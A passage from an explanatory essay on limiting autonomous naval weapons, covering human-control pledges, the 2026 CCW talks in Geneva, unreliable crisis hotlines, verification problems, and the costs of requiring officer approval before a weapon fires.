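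It is unclear whether Bessent's wording would have kept A's vehicle in port. On a strict reading, the vehicle broke the rule, because no human took part in the decision to fire. But Bessent also said the agreement was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A's officers launched a routine patrol and were involved in it. The patrol became a major military action only when the software made a mistake, and a rule that depends on the size of an operation is hard to apply to a small one that goes badly wrong.

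Under the September texts, the AI dialogue was to meet by November and the channel was to follow. There is no report of a working channel in Bessent's account or in the Chinese one from November. Lonergan points out that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification. She would judge them as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other) rather than as arms control. By that standard the channel is worth having, but officials still need to decide who answers it and what counts as an incident.

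### The talks in Geneva

States could agree on limits to the weapons themselves through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. In October, the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed that states negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the two years. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries had asked for a faster schedule, with twenty-five days of talks and a draft in 2027.

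The conference accepted the date but left open whether the resulting "instrument" should be binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) presents the result as a limited agreement. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called it a "significant step forward".

According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of armed conflict already covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, arguing that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the outcome. China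 has supported a ban in the past, but its narrow definition would cover only weapons that nobody can stop once they are running. A could probably keep its vehicle outside such a ban by adding a recall signal.

The convention works by consensus, so a majority cannot decide the matter. A large majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out several of the navies most likely to be in the strait.

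In a 2023 report adopted by consensus, the experts asked states to limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage, and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Their later drafts keep these limits and add mechanisms that destroy or disarm a weapon. The experts have also affirmed that a state is responsible for internationally wrongful acts involving such weapons, and that humans cannot transfer accountability to machines.

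The clause on responsibility adds almost nothing in the case of the carrier. It repeats the general law of state responsibility without stating whether an honest mistake is a breach, or who has to prove it. The limits are more useful, but they are meant to help forces comply with the law of armed conflict, under which a carrier is a lawful target. They also contain no figures, so A could argue that its vehicle already complies because the navy gave it a fixed patrol area, a category of target and a return date.

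States can agree on numerical limits, as they did under the same convention. Its amended protocol on land mines requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines that forces scatter from a distance to destroy themselves within 30 days. After 120 days, no more than one in a thousand may still work. However, the protocol does not apply to anti-ship mines, so states have left naval weapons out of such limits before.

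### Unanswered calls, hidden software and slower weapons

An incident channel helps only if both states use it. American officials had trouble reaching Beijing in 2001. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained that a hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. India and Pakistan had a military hotline in March 2022, but Pakistan said India did not use it to report its stray missile.

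The people at the other end often have a reason to stay silent. A duty officer may know nothing, or may lack the authority to speak before the leaders have met. Governments can reduce this problem by agreeing on a first message that needs no discussion, for example one in which A states whether any of its vehicles were in the area and whether it is trying to stop them. They can also practise. Operators test the line between Washington and Moscow every hour, so a failure would soon be obvious.

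A's promise to report is more important than B's promise to answer A's call. If B does not answer, A can still send its statement in writing, and B's leaders will have it when they meet. But when B calls and gets no answer from A, B learns nothing it can rely on, and the delay makes an attack look more likely.

Verification is a more serious difficulty. The 1972 rules cover things that a sailor can see and photograph, such as a gun pointing at a ship, but B's sailors cannot see what software A's weapons are running. Pledges of human control are the hardest of these promises to check, although they are the ones leaders most like to announce. A could promise that an officer approves every attack, then load different software the night before a patrol, and B would find out only after a sinking, if at all.

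Governments would do better to start with rules about visible behaviour. B can see an armed vehicle in the shipping lane if it is on the surface, so the two navies could agree that in peacetime armed uncrewed vehicles travel through the strait only on the surface, showing a light and transmitting a radio code. An armed uncrewed vehicle that B found submerged there in peacetime would be breaking the rule, whatever software it ran. A would lose the advantage of surprise in one narrow strait, and B would have to accept the same restriction.

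Limits also make weapons slower to fire. Suppose the vehicle has to send up an antenna and get an officer's approval before it fires, which takes twenty minutes. An attacker at 30 knots covers ten nautical miles in that time, so A's frigate could be lost before the answer comes. Transmitting the request also gives away the vehicle's position. A navy at war would probably refuse such a rule.

In peacetime the calculation is different because there are so few real attackers. In the earlier example, the software wrongly flagged two or three innocent ships a year. If an officer rejected nine out of ten of these false alarms, the vehicle would mistakenly attack only about one ship every four years. The officer might do worse, since people tend to accept a machine's recommendation. If the officer wrongly approved half of the alarms, there would still be more than one mistaken attack a year. But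 twenty minutes would often be enough to radio the carrier or ask the frigate's crew what they could see.

The two navies could therefore accept strict limits in peacetime and drop them in war. The difficult period is when relations are getting worse but war has not begun. A's admirals will want to lift the limits then, because that is when they most fear an attack. But B is also most likely to send a carrier through the strait during this period, and will find it hardest to believe that a sinking was an accident. A could promise to tell B before lifting the limits. B would probably take the message as a threat, but it could at least keep the carrier out of the strait.
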